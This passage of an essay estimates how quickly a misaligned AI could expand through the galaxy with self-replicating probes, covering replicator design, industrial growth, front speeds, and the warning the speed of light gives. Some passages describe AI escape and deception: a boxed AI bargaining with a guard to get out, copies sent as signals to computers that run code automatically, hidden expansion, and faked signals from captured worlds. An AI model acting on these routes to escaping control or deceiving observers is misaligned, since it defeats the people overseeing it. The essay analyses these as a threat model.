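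Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, has worked on closing such gaps. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, he calls near-complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication, because the factory must make every component of itself and every tool for making those components. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he argues that a probe could build a nuclear reactor from lunar material, along the lines of Britain's early Magnox reactors. He also points out that a factory could generate electricity without solar cells by using mirrors to focus sunlight onto a thermionic converter, in which heat drives electrons off a hot surface. The factory would then not need large amounts of ultrapure silicon.

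Electronics are harder to make than power plants. Freitas estimates that a tonne of robots can produce bulk parts about 1,600 times faster than microchips. To equip the full factory on schedule, the seed would need more than 700 tonnes of chip-making robots, which is more than its entire mass. Freitas instead proposes a much smaller set of these robots, half of which would spend the first 267 years copying themselves before starting on electronics.

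Centauri Dreams (2017) describes a proposal for lunar industry that would start with 8 tonnes of robots and ship their microelectronics from Earth. Shipping them is sensible for the Moon but impossible for the first probe at another star. In *Self replicating probes in SETI*, Ellery reports a way to 3D-print neural-network circuits from much the same materials as the rest of the machine. Printed circuits would probably be much bulkier than modern chips. A 500-tonne replicator could fit them, but a 30-gram one might not have room.

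The lightest replicators have the same difficulty with chemistry. Freitas thought that even a two-tonne seed would require micromechanical engineering more than ten times beyond the technology of 1980. His seed splits its ore processing among 124 refineries. In a 30-gram version with the same proportions, each refinery would weigh about 60 milligrams. Bacteria do chemistry in far less space, but they don't produce aluminium.

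### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg assume an existing automated industry with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable power. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 million joules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half of the material is suitable for solar collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit, where it starts to supply power for lifting more. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the material is removed in the last four years.

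The first square kilometre supplies enough power to lift about 33 kg of rock per second. Over five years, that rock is enough for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors, but none of them produce power until the first five-year cycle ends. The delay therefore has a much larger effect than the efficiency. A simplified calculation that keeps the lifting energy constant as the planet shrinks gives 36 years instead of 31, with a doubling time of about eight and a half months once growth becomes steady. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

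| Assumption | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| Five-year cycle, as in the paper | 36 years |
| One-year cycle | 10 years |
| Ten-year cycle | 63 years |
| Fifty-year cycle | 240 years |
| A tenth of the power for lifting | 59 years |
| One square metre of panels at the start | 50 years |

Making the cycle ten times longer adds about 200 years, while cutting the lifting power to a tenth adds only 23.

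The calculation leaves out the mass of the machines that do the work. At Freitas's rates, keeping up with the first square kilometre of collectors would take about 500 tonnes of refineries and 21,000 tonnes of robots to make and assemble parts, while the collectors weigh only 3,900 tonnes. If the industry had to copy these machines as well, the simplified calculation would give a little over 50 years. The calculation also assumes that the first square kilometre of collectors already exists. A newly landed replicator weighing 30 grams would need 27 doublings to reach that point. At one doubling a year, that would take almost as long as dismantling the planet.

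A local expansion, however, doesn't need the whole planet. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, 19 square kilometres of collectors could power the 20,000 light probes at 0.1c. The industry in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation would have built those collectors within two months of the end of the first cycle.

### How fast could an AI-run industry grow?

Newer estimates start from economic data. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He models an economy that replaces human labour with robots and computers and reinvests all its output, and finds that it could double about once a year with the production methods of 2017. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Economies grow more slowly today largely because they cannot manufacture the workers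 that new factories need.

Without fossil fuels, Binder's doubling time is closer to two years. That figure fits an asteroid or Mercury better, because neither has oil or coal. But his tables describe a continent-wide economy, with suppliers for everything from ball bearings to chips. They don't show how small a self-sufficient version could be, which matters most for a probe.

*The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, also by Binder, examines how better technology could expand the energy supply. Most of the material in a solar panel protects it during decades outdoors. A fast-growing industry could use thin panels that last only a year, since they would generate enough energy to make their replacements long before they failed. Binder finds that such a system, including its factories, could double every ten days to a month. It would need abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody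 yet makes at scale. He adds that robots and silicon chips have much longer supply chains and might grow more slowly. Some algae double within hours, but they can't generate electricity or hold a large structure together.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also expects chips to take longest. It divides AI progress into software, chip design and chip production, and finds the longest delays in production because new chip factories take years to build. It still puts the chance that automated chip production alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 80%, since doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, as long as raw materials hold out.

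Binder's work on energy is the only public attempt that Epoch AI knows of to combine detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Epoch AI gives the self-replicating interstellar probe as an example of a technology that researchers should analyse this way. They would define the machine, state how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimate how long the work would take. Nobody has published such an estimate for a probe, so the optimistic and sceptical cases both rely on numbers taken from other work.

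| | Optimistic case | Sceptical case |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest working replicator | 30 grams, by comparison with seeds | Hundreds of tonnes, as in Freitas |
| Materials | Common elements only | A mix of elements like that of existing industry |
| Electronics | Simple circuits printed on site | Chip-making holds back everything else |
| Doubling time | Two weeks, if chips and robots can keep up with solar power | 52 years |
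| Growth needed for 20,000 launches at 0.1c | About 16 months | About 1,800 years |

A doubling time of one to two years lies between these cases and gives a build time of 34 to 68 years. This doubling time has the best support of any figure here because it comes from real factories, although they are on Earth. The two-week figure applies only to energy supply, and the 52-year figure assumes the mix of materials that industry used in the 1970s and technology only about ten times better than it had then. An AI that could design an interstellar probe could probably improve on both the materials and the methods.

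### The delay before the first launch

An AI that started on Earth could take over existing industry instead of growing from a seed, but it would first have to automate that industry. AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but according to Binder, the factories and machines needed to automate production did not exist as of August 2026. He expects the first doubling of total output to take several years even if AI could do all human work today, because the economy has few robots and too few machine tools to build faster.

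Energy would hardly delay the launch of a 30-gram replicator. With its fusion rocket it weighs 99 grams, and sending that mass at 0.1c takes about 25 gigawatt-hours of electricity if the launcher is 50% efficient. Because speed falls with the fourth root of payload mass, an array the size of Starshot's could send the same payload at about 0.06c. The AI would have to wait for the launcher and, above all, for the research needed to build a working replicator and a tiny fusion engine.

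A 500-tonne replicator would need much more industry. One launch a year at 0.1c takes about 47 terawatts of electricity, compared with Binder's figure of 18 terawatts for all the power the world uses today. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in two more. Since electricity is only part of the 18 terawatts, the first heavy launch would be roughly a decade away. Solar panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, enough for some 130 launches a year, so launching more than that would have to wait for industry in space.

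Launching 20,000 heavy probes within a year would require power use to double about 16 times from its present level. At one to two years per doubling, that would take 16 to 32 years, plus a few more for the slow start. Cotra's estimate of near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two is therefore much too early for a fleet like this, unless the doubling time falls to weeks. The estimate might be right for a few very light probes if the research went quickly. The collectors for the heavy fleet would weigh about 8 trillion tonnes, comparable to what the AI in AI 2027 puts into orbit within five years of its takeover. To complete 16 doublings in those five years, that AI's industry would have to double about every four months.

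## From the speed of one probe to the speed of the expansion front

While a new factory grows, the edge of the settled region stays where it is. An expansion that advances in steps is therefore slower than its own probes. If each hop covers a distance h at probe speed v, and the replication time is T, the front speed is

v_front = h ÷ (h/v + T).

Barlow considers probes that travel at 0.01c, hop 100 light years at a time and need 1,000 years to build successors. Each hop takes 10,000 years, so with the building time included, the front moves at 10/11 of the probe speed and crosses the galaxy in about 10 million years. He compares this with a model in which probes flew ten times faster but could not copy themselves, and exploration took about 100 million years.

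With the same hop and pause, a probe at 0.99c would fly for 101 years and then build for 1,000. Its front would move at about 0.09c, so making the probe 99 times faster makes the front only ten times faster. Inverting the formula shows why:

1/v_front = 1/v + T/h.

The pause between hops adds a fixed delay per light year, however fast the probe is. The front therefore cannot move faster than the hop length divided by the pause length, h/T, which is 0.02c for 10-light-year hops and 500-year pauses.

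| Probe speed | 10 ly hop, 2-year pause | 10 ly hop, 50-year pause | 10 ly hop, 500-year pause | 100 ly hop, 50-year pause | 100 ly hop, 1,000-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.010c | 0.0095c | 0.0067c | 0.010c | 0.0091c |
| 0.1c | 0.098c | 0.067c | 0.017c | 0.095c | 0.050c |
| 0.5c | 0.45c | 0.14c | 0.0192c | 0.40c | 0.083c |
| 0.99c | 0.83c | 0.17c | 0.0196c | 0.66c | 0.091c |

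A factory that doubles every two weeks needs a pause of roughly two years, and one that doubles about once a year needs 50 years. How much the pauses slow the front depends only on the ratio of pause to hop, so making both ten times longer leaves the front's speed unchanged.

A faster probe can produce a slower front, because its launcher takes more factory doublings to build. If factories double every 52 years and each one launches probes at 10,000 stars, replication takes about 1,800 years for probes at 0.1c, 2,400 years at 0.5c and 2,900 years at 0.99c. With 100-light-year hops, the fronts would move at 0.036c, 0.038c and 0.033c, so an AI with factories this slow would not spread faster by developing antimatter engines.

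Slow braking also lengthens the cycle. A craft travelling at 0.1c would cross the last light year in ten years, but stopping with a magnetic sail stretches that to about 52. The spacing of the stars slows the front a little more. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same formula but lets each probe fly to a random star within its range. When pauses are short, the effective hop is about two thirds of the range. In Barlow's case, this lowers the front speed from 0.0091c to about 0.0087c. An AI trying to spread quickly could avoid most of this loss by choosing targets near the limit of its range.

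### High fan-out

The high fan-out in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan avoids the building pauses in the formula because it lets probes fly directly to their targets. At 0.5c, a direct flight to a star 1,000 light years away takes 2,000 years. A chain of 10-light-year hops at the same speed, with 500-year pauses, would take more than 51,000 years.

Replication at other stars might not affect how fast the AI spreads within about 100 light years of its home system. The AI could launch probes from home to all 10,000 or so systems in that region, and the first probe to reach each one would have come directly. The front would then move at the full probe speed.

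Extending this to the whole galaxy takes little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. With their light replicator, fusion braking and two probes per star, a full Dyson swarm could supply the launch energy in about 0.4 seconds for probes at 0.1c, or in under 40 minutes at 0.5c. Launching the probes could take much longer than collecting the energy, since a launcher that fired 1,000 every second would need 16 years to send all 500 billion.

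A probe that can steer could correct errors in its aim with small changes in velocity. An error of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) would make it miss a star 100 light years away by about 31 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. At 0.1c, a sideways push of about 150 metres per second soon after launch would correct this. The star would also move during the 1,000-year flight, by about a tenth of a light year at a typical speed of 30 km per second. If the sender had misjudged the star's sideways motion by 1 km per second, the probe would have to change its own sideways speed by about that much, which is tiny compared with its cruising speed of 30,000 km per second. But it would need a working telescope and computer to notice the error.

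Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a payload inert enough to survive an interstellar flight could survive a much longer one. But a probe that has to navigate cannot be entirely inert. At 0.1c, a flight of 50,000 light years takes 500,000 years. Lubin and colleagues' calculation implies that the probe's electronics would absorb about 3 million rads from cosmic rays in that time, which is near or beyond the limit for hardened chips. A probe that stopped every few hundred light years could replace its electronics before they failed.

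Dust also limits long direct flights. At 0.5c, the flux rule for large grains gives about six fatal hits per probe over 1,000 light years, so the sender would need to launch about 400 probes for each one that arrived. Stopping every 100 light years, with 50-year pauses, would avoid most of these losses, and the front would still advance at 0.40c.

By the same rule, an unshielded flight of 100 light years at 0.99c would be hopeless, and one of 10 light years would need about 30 probes. With 50-year pauses between 10-light-year hops, the front would move at only 0.17c, much slower than 0.5c probes could achieve with longer hops. If large grains are ten times rarer than the rule predicts, 0.99c probes could also make 100-light-year hops, and their front would move at 0.66c. The front speed of the fastest probes therefore depends on how common large dust grains are, which nobody has measured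 well.

### Models in which the spread stalls

Several models produce much slower fronts because they describe population growth. In Eric Jones's 1978 model, reviewed by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, only well-populated planets send out ships, and the front moves at 6% of the ships' speed. William Newman and Carl Sagan then assumed lower birth rates and found that filling the Milky Way could take longer than the galaxy's present age. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, contrasts this diffusion with an expansion run as an engineering project, whose frontier moves at a large fraction of the speed of its craft. He names an accidental AI catastrophe as one possible cause of such an expansion. An AI that launches probes as soon as it can build them would not need to wait for a planet's population to grow.

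Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, used percolation theory to propose a different way for the spread to stop. The theory describes how a liquid seeps through porous material and sometimes gets stuck. In his model, ships have a maximum range, and communication delays make every colony develop its own culture. Each new colony has a probability P of colonizing others, and otherwise never sends out a ship. If P is below a critical value, every expansion ends up enclosed by colonies that have stopped expanding. Even above that value, the expansion leaves some regions empty, and people in one of those regions would be safe without defending themselves.

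Landis chose a P of one third and about five neighbours within range. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, simulated two variants of the model. In the first, colonies eventually died, which opened gaps in the shell. In the second, they had a small chance of changing their minds. The expansion eventually reached every site if colonies lived long enough in the first variant, or if they had any chance of changing their minds in the second.

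High fan-out weakens the percolation argument even without these changes. If each new colony has a one-in-three chance of continuing, the chance that five of them all stop is 13%. For a thousand colonies it is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁶. Barlow makes the same objection to Landis, and adds that colonies in neighbouring systems could exchange information, find an unexplored region and send more probes there. The size of the voids is also in doubt. Centauri Dreams (2012) describes a three-dimensional simulation by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman in which the largest interior void after 250,000 years was only about 30 light years across. A later percolation model by the physicist Osame Kinouchi and colleagues does produce large voids and slow growth, so the result depends on the rules for spreading.

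A shortage of suitable stars could also halt a front. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call this the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which a world that looks habitable turns out to be unfit for settlers. They find that if the stars stood still, an expansion could spread freely only where the average distance to the fourth-nearest suitable system was within a probe's range. Near the Sun, about 38% of stars would have to be suitable if the range were 10 light years, but only one in 2,600 if it were 100 light years.

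However, stars move, and eventually they bring new targets within range. In simulations of 10,000 suitable systems, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that a front with too few targets kept advancing with the fastest stars. At about 100 km per second, or 1/3,000 of the speed of light, it would cross the galaxy within 300 million years. A front limited in this way would be slow enough to ignore for millions of years at most distances.

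The model can also leave parts of the galaxy empty after the front has passed, because settlements die out. If settlements last T_s years and can each launch a probe every T_l years, the share of suitable systems that are occupied settles at 1 − T_l/T_s. Settlements that launched once a century and lasted a million years would occupy 99.99% of suitable systems. Short lifetimes make a large difference only if settlements often die out before they can replace themselves.

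The Aurora effect probably matters much less for machines. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, distinguishes a species looking for pleasant worlds from replicating probes, which spread whether or not a world is pleasant. For probes, the fraction of suitable systems depends mainly on how well their designers have solved the closure problem.

### Copying errors and changes of mind

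Self-replicating machines could also fail because each generation builds the next one slightly worse. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares them with living cells, where the ribosomes that build proteins are made partly of protein. A ribosome that makes too many mistakes builds worse ribosomes, until protein production collapses in what biologists call an error catastrophe.

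His toy model assumes that every replication loses 5% of the probe's function, so that after n generations the remaining share is S = 0.95ⁿ. The replication time in years is

T = 425 ÷ (S − 0.1).

The time a probe takes to copy itself starts at 500 years and grows without limit as copying errors reduce the probes' function towards 10%, which it reaches after 45 generations. With probes travelling at 0.01c in hops of 5 light years, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The expansion never gets past 225 light years, a distance it would have covered in 45,000 years without copying errors.

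This limits the number of generations, and the limit works out to 225 light years only because the hops are so short. With 100-light-year hops, 45 generations would cover 4,500 light years. Probes in a high fan-out expansion that needed only three generations would lose 14% of their function, and the third replication would take about 560 years instead of 500.

Error-correcting codes protect the blueprint by storing extra data that a computer can use to detect and repair damage. The simplest version keeps several copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. Suppose the blueprint has 10¹⁵ bits, about as many as Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the connections in a human brain. Suppose also that a long flight damages one bit in a million at random. With nine copies, the chance of even one wrong bit across 100 billion replications would be about 1%. In the diamond memory described earlier,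 all nine copies would weigh less than a millionth of a gram. Wiley adds that a checksum, a short number computed from the data, could stop a probe from building anything if the blueprint had changed.

Wiley also compares probe replication to cell division. Filling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, so he infers that the risk of a runaway mutation would be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk of cancer. The comparison is loose, because building a probe is far more complicated than dividing a cell and nobody knows a probe's error rate. The calculation for the nine copies is better evidence, though it covers only random damage to the data, not design mistakes.

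Codes that protect the blueprint do not fully answer Kowald, because the errors he describes occur in the machinery. A cutting tool can wear out of shape while every bit of its blueprint stays correct. But the factory can measure its tools against a correct blueprint and reject the bad ones. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the catastrophe, just as healthy cells keep their error rate stable. He argues that they wouldn't make the effort, because more inspection slows replication and builders who live a few thousand years at most have little interest in probes that arrive much later. An AI with no natural lifespan and a goal that extends across the galaxy would have good reason to make the effort, unless a rival forced it to sacrifice accuracy for speed.

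Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that some mutated probes might start to prey on the others. Wiley replies that predators would also have to stop and replicate, so they could hardly overtake a front already moving away from them. They could block expansion in one direction, leaving an unexplored region behind them, but many separate predators would have to appear all around the expansion to enclose it.

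The stalling models also depend on colonies making different choices, but an AI's probes would begin as copies of one program with the same goals. Kowald's claim that such machines "will never change their minds" is too confident if they can learn and redesign themselves. A replicator that improves its successors has to pass on its goals, which is the problem the AI's makers failed to solve. An AI that saw this risk might forbid its copies to alter themselves, or avoid sending them where it could not supervise them. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that high fan-out leaves few generations in which goals could drift and makes central control easier. If each system sends probes to a thousand others, the front can also keep moving even when most of the new replicators give up.

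### From galaxy to galaxy

Flights between galaxies take so long that building time barely affects the front speed. At 0.99c, the flight from Andromeda takes about 2.5 million years, so a 1,000-year pause lowers the front speed by 0.04%, and lowering it by 1% would take a 25,000-year pause. Olson counts an expansion as aggressive even if it stops to replicate, as long as the stops are short compared with the flights. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, treat front speed and probe speed as nearly equal, and Kipping's model leaves out the delay.

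This holds only if one of the first systems reached in each galaxy launches probes to other galaxies. If the expansion had to cross each galaxy in short hops at 0.02c before moving on to the next, each crossing would take about 5 million years, twice as long as the flight from Andromeda.

Over billions of light years, stopping even has an advantage. Olson and Ord note that probes going from galaxy to galaxy would start each flight at full speed again, so the expansion of the universe would not slow their front as it slows Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, which fly directly to the farthest galaxies. The speed of a single probe is therefore a good estimate of the front's speed for an AI that began in another galaxy, but it could be far too high for one that began a few thousand light years away.

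### Copies sent by signal

A copy of the AI sent as a signal travels at the speed of light but needs a compatible receiver, so it is easier to send one between systems the AI has already settled than to strangers who may not have a receiver.

In the AI's own network, the probes build the receivers, so a replicator could carry only what it needed to build a factory and an antenna, then receive the rest of the AI by radio or laser. Sending 100 terabytes, the amount Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a human brain, would take a year at 25 megabits per second. Barlow worries that the link might be too slow for large updates and suggests sending the data on small, fast probes instead. He also warns that accepting updates would expose the settled systems to computer viruses.

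Signals like these don't advance the front, because a probe has to arrive before anything can receive them. They can carry later improvements to the front, but they take longer to catch up with a faster one, which makes a fast expansion harder to improve or control from home. A signal sent t years after the first launch reaches a front moving at speed v in year t/(1 − v/c). If the AI finds a better design after 100 years, the design reaches a 0.5c front in year 200 and a 0.99c front in year 10,000.

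People living around other stars might already have built the receivers. If their computers installed software from Earth automatically, a misaligned AI on Earth could reach them without launching a probe, and its copy could arrive with the first news of the takeover. Digital signatures would not help if the AI had captured the keys used to sign updates. The settlers could prevent this by refusing to run any code they had not inspected, which would be inconvenient but much easier than stopping a probe.

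The sender of an unsolicited message has to persuade strangers to build or provide the computer that runs it. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody could be certain of making a complex message safe. Recipients could study plain text or a simple picture on paper, but they would have to run code to unpack a compressed message. The message might also include an AI that answers questions about a galactic library.

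Hippke and Learned imagine that cautious recipients run this AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or makes a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. They reason that if it has some chance of escape in every period, it will eventually get out. At 1% a year, escape becomes more likely than not after 69 years. But this assumes that the chance does not shrink towards zero and that the keepers never end the experiment. If many observatories receive the message, keeping it in one place is impossible anyway.

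They note that sending a malicious message would cost less than sending warships. But they consider the risk very small and encourage people to read a message if one arrives, because the benefits could be large. An AI could spread this way only to places where somebody is listening, and people on Earth have had radio telescopes for less than a century.

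## How much warning the speed of light allows

Light from a launch reaches a distant observer before the probes do. If the distance is D, the light takes D/c and a front moving at speed v takes D/v. The warning time is the difference:

warning time = D × (1/v − 1/c).

With D in light years and v as a fraction of c, the warning time is D × (1/v − 1) years. The table covers the case where the launch is the first visible sign and the probes fly directly to the observer, so the front moves at the full probe speed.

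| Speed | From Proxima Centauri | From 100 light years | From Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 420 years | 9,900 years | 250 million years |
| 0.1c | 38 years | 900 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5c | 4.2 years | 100 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.99c | 16 days | 1 year | 25,000 years |

Any stop on the way adds its full duration to the warning. A 0.99c front that covers 100 light years in ten hops, with nine 50-year pauses between them, gives 451 years of warning instead of one. Slow braking also adds warning. A 0.1c probe that uses a magnetic sail to stop over the last light year arrives about 42 years later than one that doesn't slow down, which would more than double the warning from Proxima.

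The warning also grows if observers can see the AI's industry before the first launch. If they saw the dismantling of a planet like Mercury from the start, and the AI launched only after finishing it 31 years later, the warning from Proxima would grow from 16 days to 31 years. At short range, the time spent on preparations can matter much more than the speed of the probes. An AI that needed only a few light probes could launch them early, leaving observers little of this extra warning.

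### "Nearly upon us"

Scott Aaronson's argument in *Once we can see them, it's too late* starts from Robin Hanson's idea that a civilization intent on spreading would push its technology to the limits of physics within about 10 million years. From outside, it would look like a sphere growing at almost c. Nobody could detect the sphere until light from its edge arrived, and by then the sphere itself would be "nearly upon us". (A commenter on Aaronson's blog, Daniel Varga, had suggested the same thing in 2008.)

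When light from the launch reaches an observer, a front moving at speed v has already covered a fraction v/c of the distance to that observer. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) uses this relation. Only 1% of the distance is left at 0.99c, but half is left at 0.5c and 90% at 0.1c.

Whether the warning comes too late depends on how many years it gives, and for a front moving at a given speed, that number grows with distance. A front that starts a billion light years away and moves at 0.99c gives 10 million years of warning, the same amount of time Aaronson allows for a civilization to reach the limits of technology. The front's speed would have to be within one part in 10 million of c to cut the warning from that distance to less than a century.

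Physicists have done the same calculation for vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at almost the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. According to *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025), if a bubble started 100 million light years away and its wall moved slower than light by one part in 100 million, the wall would arrive a year after the bubble's light. *Signals of Doomsday III* (2026) finds that even a difference of one part in a trillion would give several hours of warning from a billion light years away.

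A bubble gets its energy from the space it converts, but a launcher has to supply a probe's energy. With Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket, a probe that had to stop a 30-gram replicator from one part in 100 million below c would need a launch mass of about 630 tonnes, compared with 3.2 kg if it travelled at 0.99c. Launching 630 tonnes at the higher speed would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in one second. An AI with a Dyson swarm could supply that much energy for some targets, but the probes would arrive only 1% sooner than at 0.99c, so it would have to value surprise very highly to choose the higher speed.

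Aaronson's "too late" is more convincing if the observers want room to expand. If they set out towards the front at its own speed as soon as they see it, they meet it after half the warning time, having covered (1 − v/c)/2 of the original distance, or half a percent at 0.99c. Olson finds that, for this reason, a higher practical speed limit helps a latecomer only up to a point, after which the other side's head start outweighs the benefit of greater speed.

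Observers also lose any part of the warning window that passed before they had telescopes. If a front travelling from Andromeda at 0.99c were due to arrive next century, it would already have been visible for almost 25,000 years, but nobody on Earth could have recognised it for nearly all of that time.

### Three meanings of "no warning"

People who expect no warning may mean that the window is short, that an observer is unlikely to be living during it, or that nothing is visible during it. These claims are independent and require different assumptions.

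People would have little warning before a misaligned AI arrived only if it started nearby or travelled extremely close to the speed of light (c). At 0.99c, it would give little warning to people a few light years away, but far more to people in another galaxy.

If the front moves at a large fraction of c, an observer is unlikely to be living inside the window, even if the window lasts for millions of years. Light from the launch fills a sphere, and the front fills a smaller sphere inside it. Observers in the window are in the region between the two, which makes up 1 − (v/c)³ of the larger sphere, or 3% at 0.99c and 88% at 0.5c. Hanson's post *Why We Can’t See Grabby Aliens* uses similar reasoning to explain why we see no aliens. The reasoning doesn't apply to human settlers who left Earth before an AI took over. They would already be at their new star when the first light arrived, and would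 live through the whole window.

An expansion would give no visible warning only if the launch and everything after it stayed faint or hidden until the probes arrived. The forum post *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that an expanding civilization might put off building Dyson swarms for years or decades to delay detection. If the expansion started 100 light years away, a few decades of concealment would cover the whole warning period for a front moving at 0.99c, but would barely shorten the 900 years of warning from one moving at 0.1c. The small, slow probes that Ivliev describes would have to go unnoticed for thousands of years.

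At the highest speeds, the AI might not need to hide the systems it settles. If a system's appearance changes only years after a probe arrives, a front of probes moving at 0.99c will reach an observer before the light from that change does, unless the observer is hundreds of light years away. Closer observers would have only the launch site to watch.

### Alarm signals

Someone at the launch site could also send a deliberate alarm. If it leaves some years after the probes, the warning shrinks by exactly that delay. The alarm still overtakes the probes if the delay is shorter than the window, so it is useless to anyone closer than

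delay ÷ (1/v − 1/c).

An alarm sent ten years after the probes launch would overtake them 1.1 light years out if they travel at 0.1c, 10 light years out at 0.5c and 990 light years out at 0.99c. A settlement under attack could pass the alarm on. If it did so when the first probe arrived, neighbours 10 light years farther out would have 37 days' warning before 0.99c probes could reach them. They would have another 50 years if the AI needed that long to build those probes in the captured system.

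Settlements could also exchange regular signals and treat silence as an alarm, since the end of a signal travels at the speed of light too. A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* points out a weakness: an attacker could keep a captured civilization's signals going as camouflage.

The safest time to send an alarm is before a misaligned AI exists. Miller and Turchin propose using existing transmitters, such as NASA's Deep Space Network, to tell other civilizations that Earth may soon produce a misaligned AI and that they should not run any code it sends. They would start with distant targets, because the gap between the message's arrival and the AI's grows with distance. In one example from the discussion under their post, a ship leaves for Andromeda at 0.9c about a year after the message and arrives some 280,000 years after it.

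The warning could arrive in time, but it is much less clear that anyone could receive it. Another commenter asked how large a receiver in Andromeda would have to be to pick up a $50 million transmission, but nobody gave a figure. Turchin knew of no test of CosmicOS, the artificial language the post suggests. Warning human settlers would avoid most of these difficulties, because the sender would know their location and language.

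### Why the front seems to move faster than light

A front coming straight at an observer follows close behind its own light. Light from each later stage has less distance to cover, so the observer sees the entire journey compressed into the warning time. The apparent speed is therefore the distance divided by the warning time, or

v ÷ (1 − v/c).

The front appears to approach at 0.11c if its true speed is 0.1c, at exactly c if it is 0.5c, and at 99c if it is 0.99c. The apparent speed can exceed c, though no probe does, because observers see the front where it was when the light left it. A 0.99c front that appears to be 50 light years away is really half a light year away.

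Astronomers have measured the same effect in matter thrown out by explosions. In *Extreme superluminal expansion traces an ultra-narrow GRB jet across relativistic regimes*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the brightest gamma-ray burst on record, whose narrow jet points almost directly at Earth. Five days after the burst, its radio image seemed to grow at about 90c. By 300 days, gas in the jet's path had slowed it enough to reduce this apparent speed to about 6c.

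The delay also distorts the front's apparent shape. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, calculates how a growing sphere looks when light from its near side arrives long before light from its far side. The sphere appears stretched towards the observer, and a fast-growing one looks surprisingly small. His formula implies that a front covers a fraction (1 − v/c)/2 of the sky as it arrives, which is 45% at 0.1c and 0.5% at 0.99c.

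That half percent is a disc 16 degrees across, about thirty times as wide as the full Moon. If the front started 100 light years away, the disc would look wider than the Moon after a little over three weeks, reach almost 5 degrees after six months, and more than triple in width over the last six months. This assumes that everything behind the front changes its appearance at once. In practice the disc would be almost empty, because only about a dozen of the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light years of the launch site would look altered by the time the front arrived. If construction took longer than a year, only the launch site would.

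The sender's information is out of date too. An AI sees a target 100 light years away as it was a century ago, so a probe sent at 0.99c arrives 201 years after the scene the AI saw when choosing the target. At 0.1c, the gap is 1,100 years. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel with a Lorentz factor of about 10,000, whose crew would see humanity go from hunting and gathering to interstellar spacecraft in about a year. Light that such a vessel emitted one light year from Earth would arrive only 0.16 seconds before the vessel.

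### Billions of light years

Over very long distances, space expands while the probes are flying. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by measuring distance in co-moving coordinates, which stay fixed as galaxies drift apart, and time in conformal units, each of which lasts longer in ordinary years as the universe grows. The warning formula keeps its form in these units, but converting back to ordinary years lengthens the result. For a front now becoming visible 3 billion light years away (measured at today's size of the universe), the warning at 0.5c is about 3.3 billion years instead of 3 billion. At 0.99c, the warning is so short that the correction hardly matters.

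A slow front may never reach Earth. Olson estimates that light leaving today can travel at most about 16.7 billion light years, again measured at today's size of the universe. A front moving at speed v covers only v/c times as far as light does in the same time. If a front 3 billion light years away has just become visible and is moving at less than about 0.15c, it would never arrive, although people could watch it grow.

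These figures assume that the front keeps the same speed relative to the galaxies it passes, as it does when probes stop along the way and launch successors. A probe that coasts the whole distance slows down relative to those galaxies as the universe expands. If it starts at 0.99c and the universe grows by a quarter during its flight, it ends at about 0.984c, which gives the observers some extra warning time.

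### Gaining a century

*Hidden universal expansion* raises the possibility that a hundred years of warning would be enough to develop AI quickly, build a Dyson swarm and launch escape ships. By the warning formula, a front leaves at least that much time only if its speed is no more than c × D/(D + 100), with D in light years.

| Distance from the launch | Fastest front that leaves a century |
|---|---|
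| Proxima Centauri | 0.04c |
| 10 light years | 0.09c |
| 50 light years | 0.33c |
| 100 light years | 0.5c |
| 1,000 light years | 0.91c |
| Andromeda | 0.99996c |

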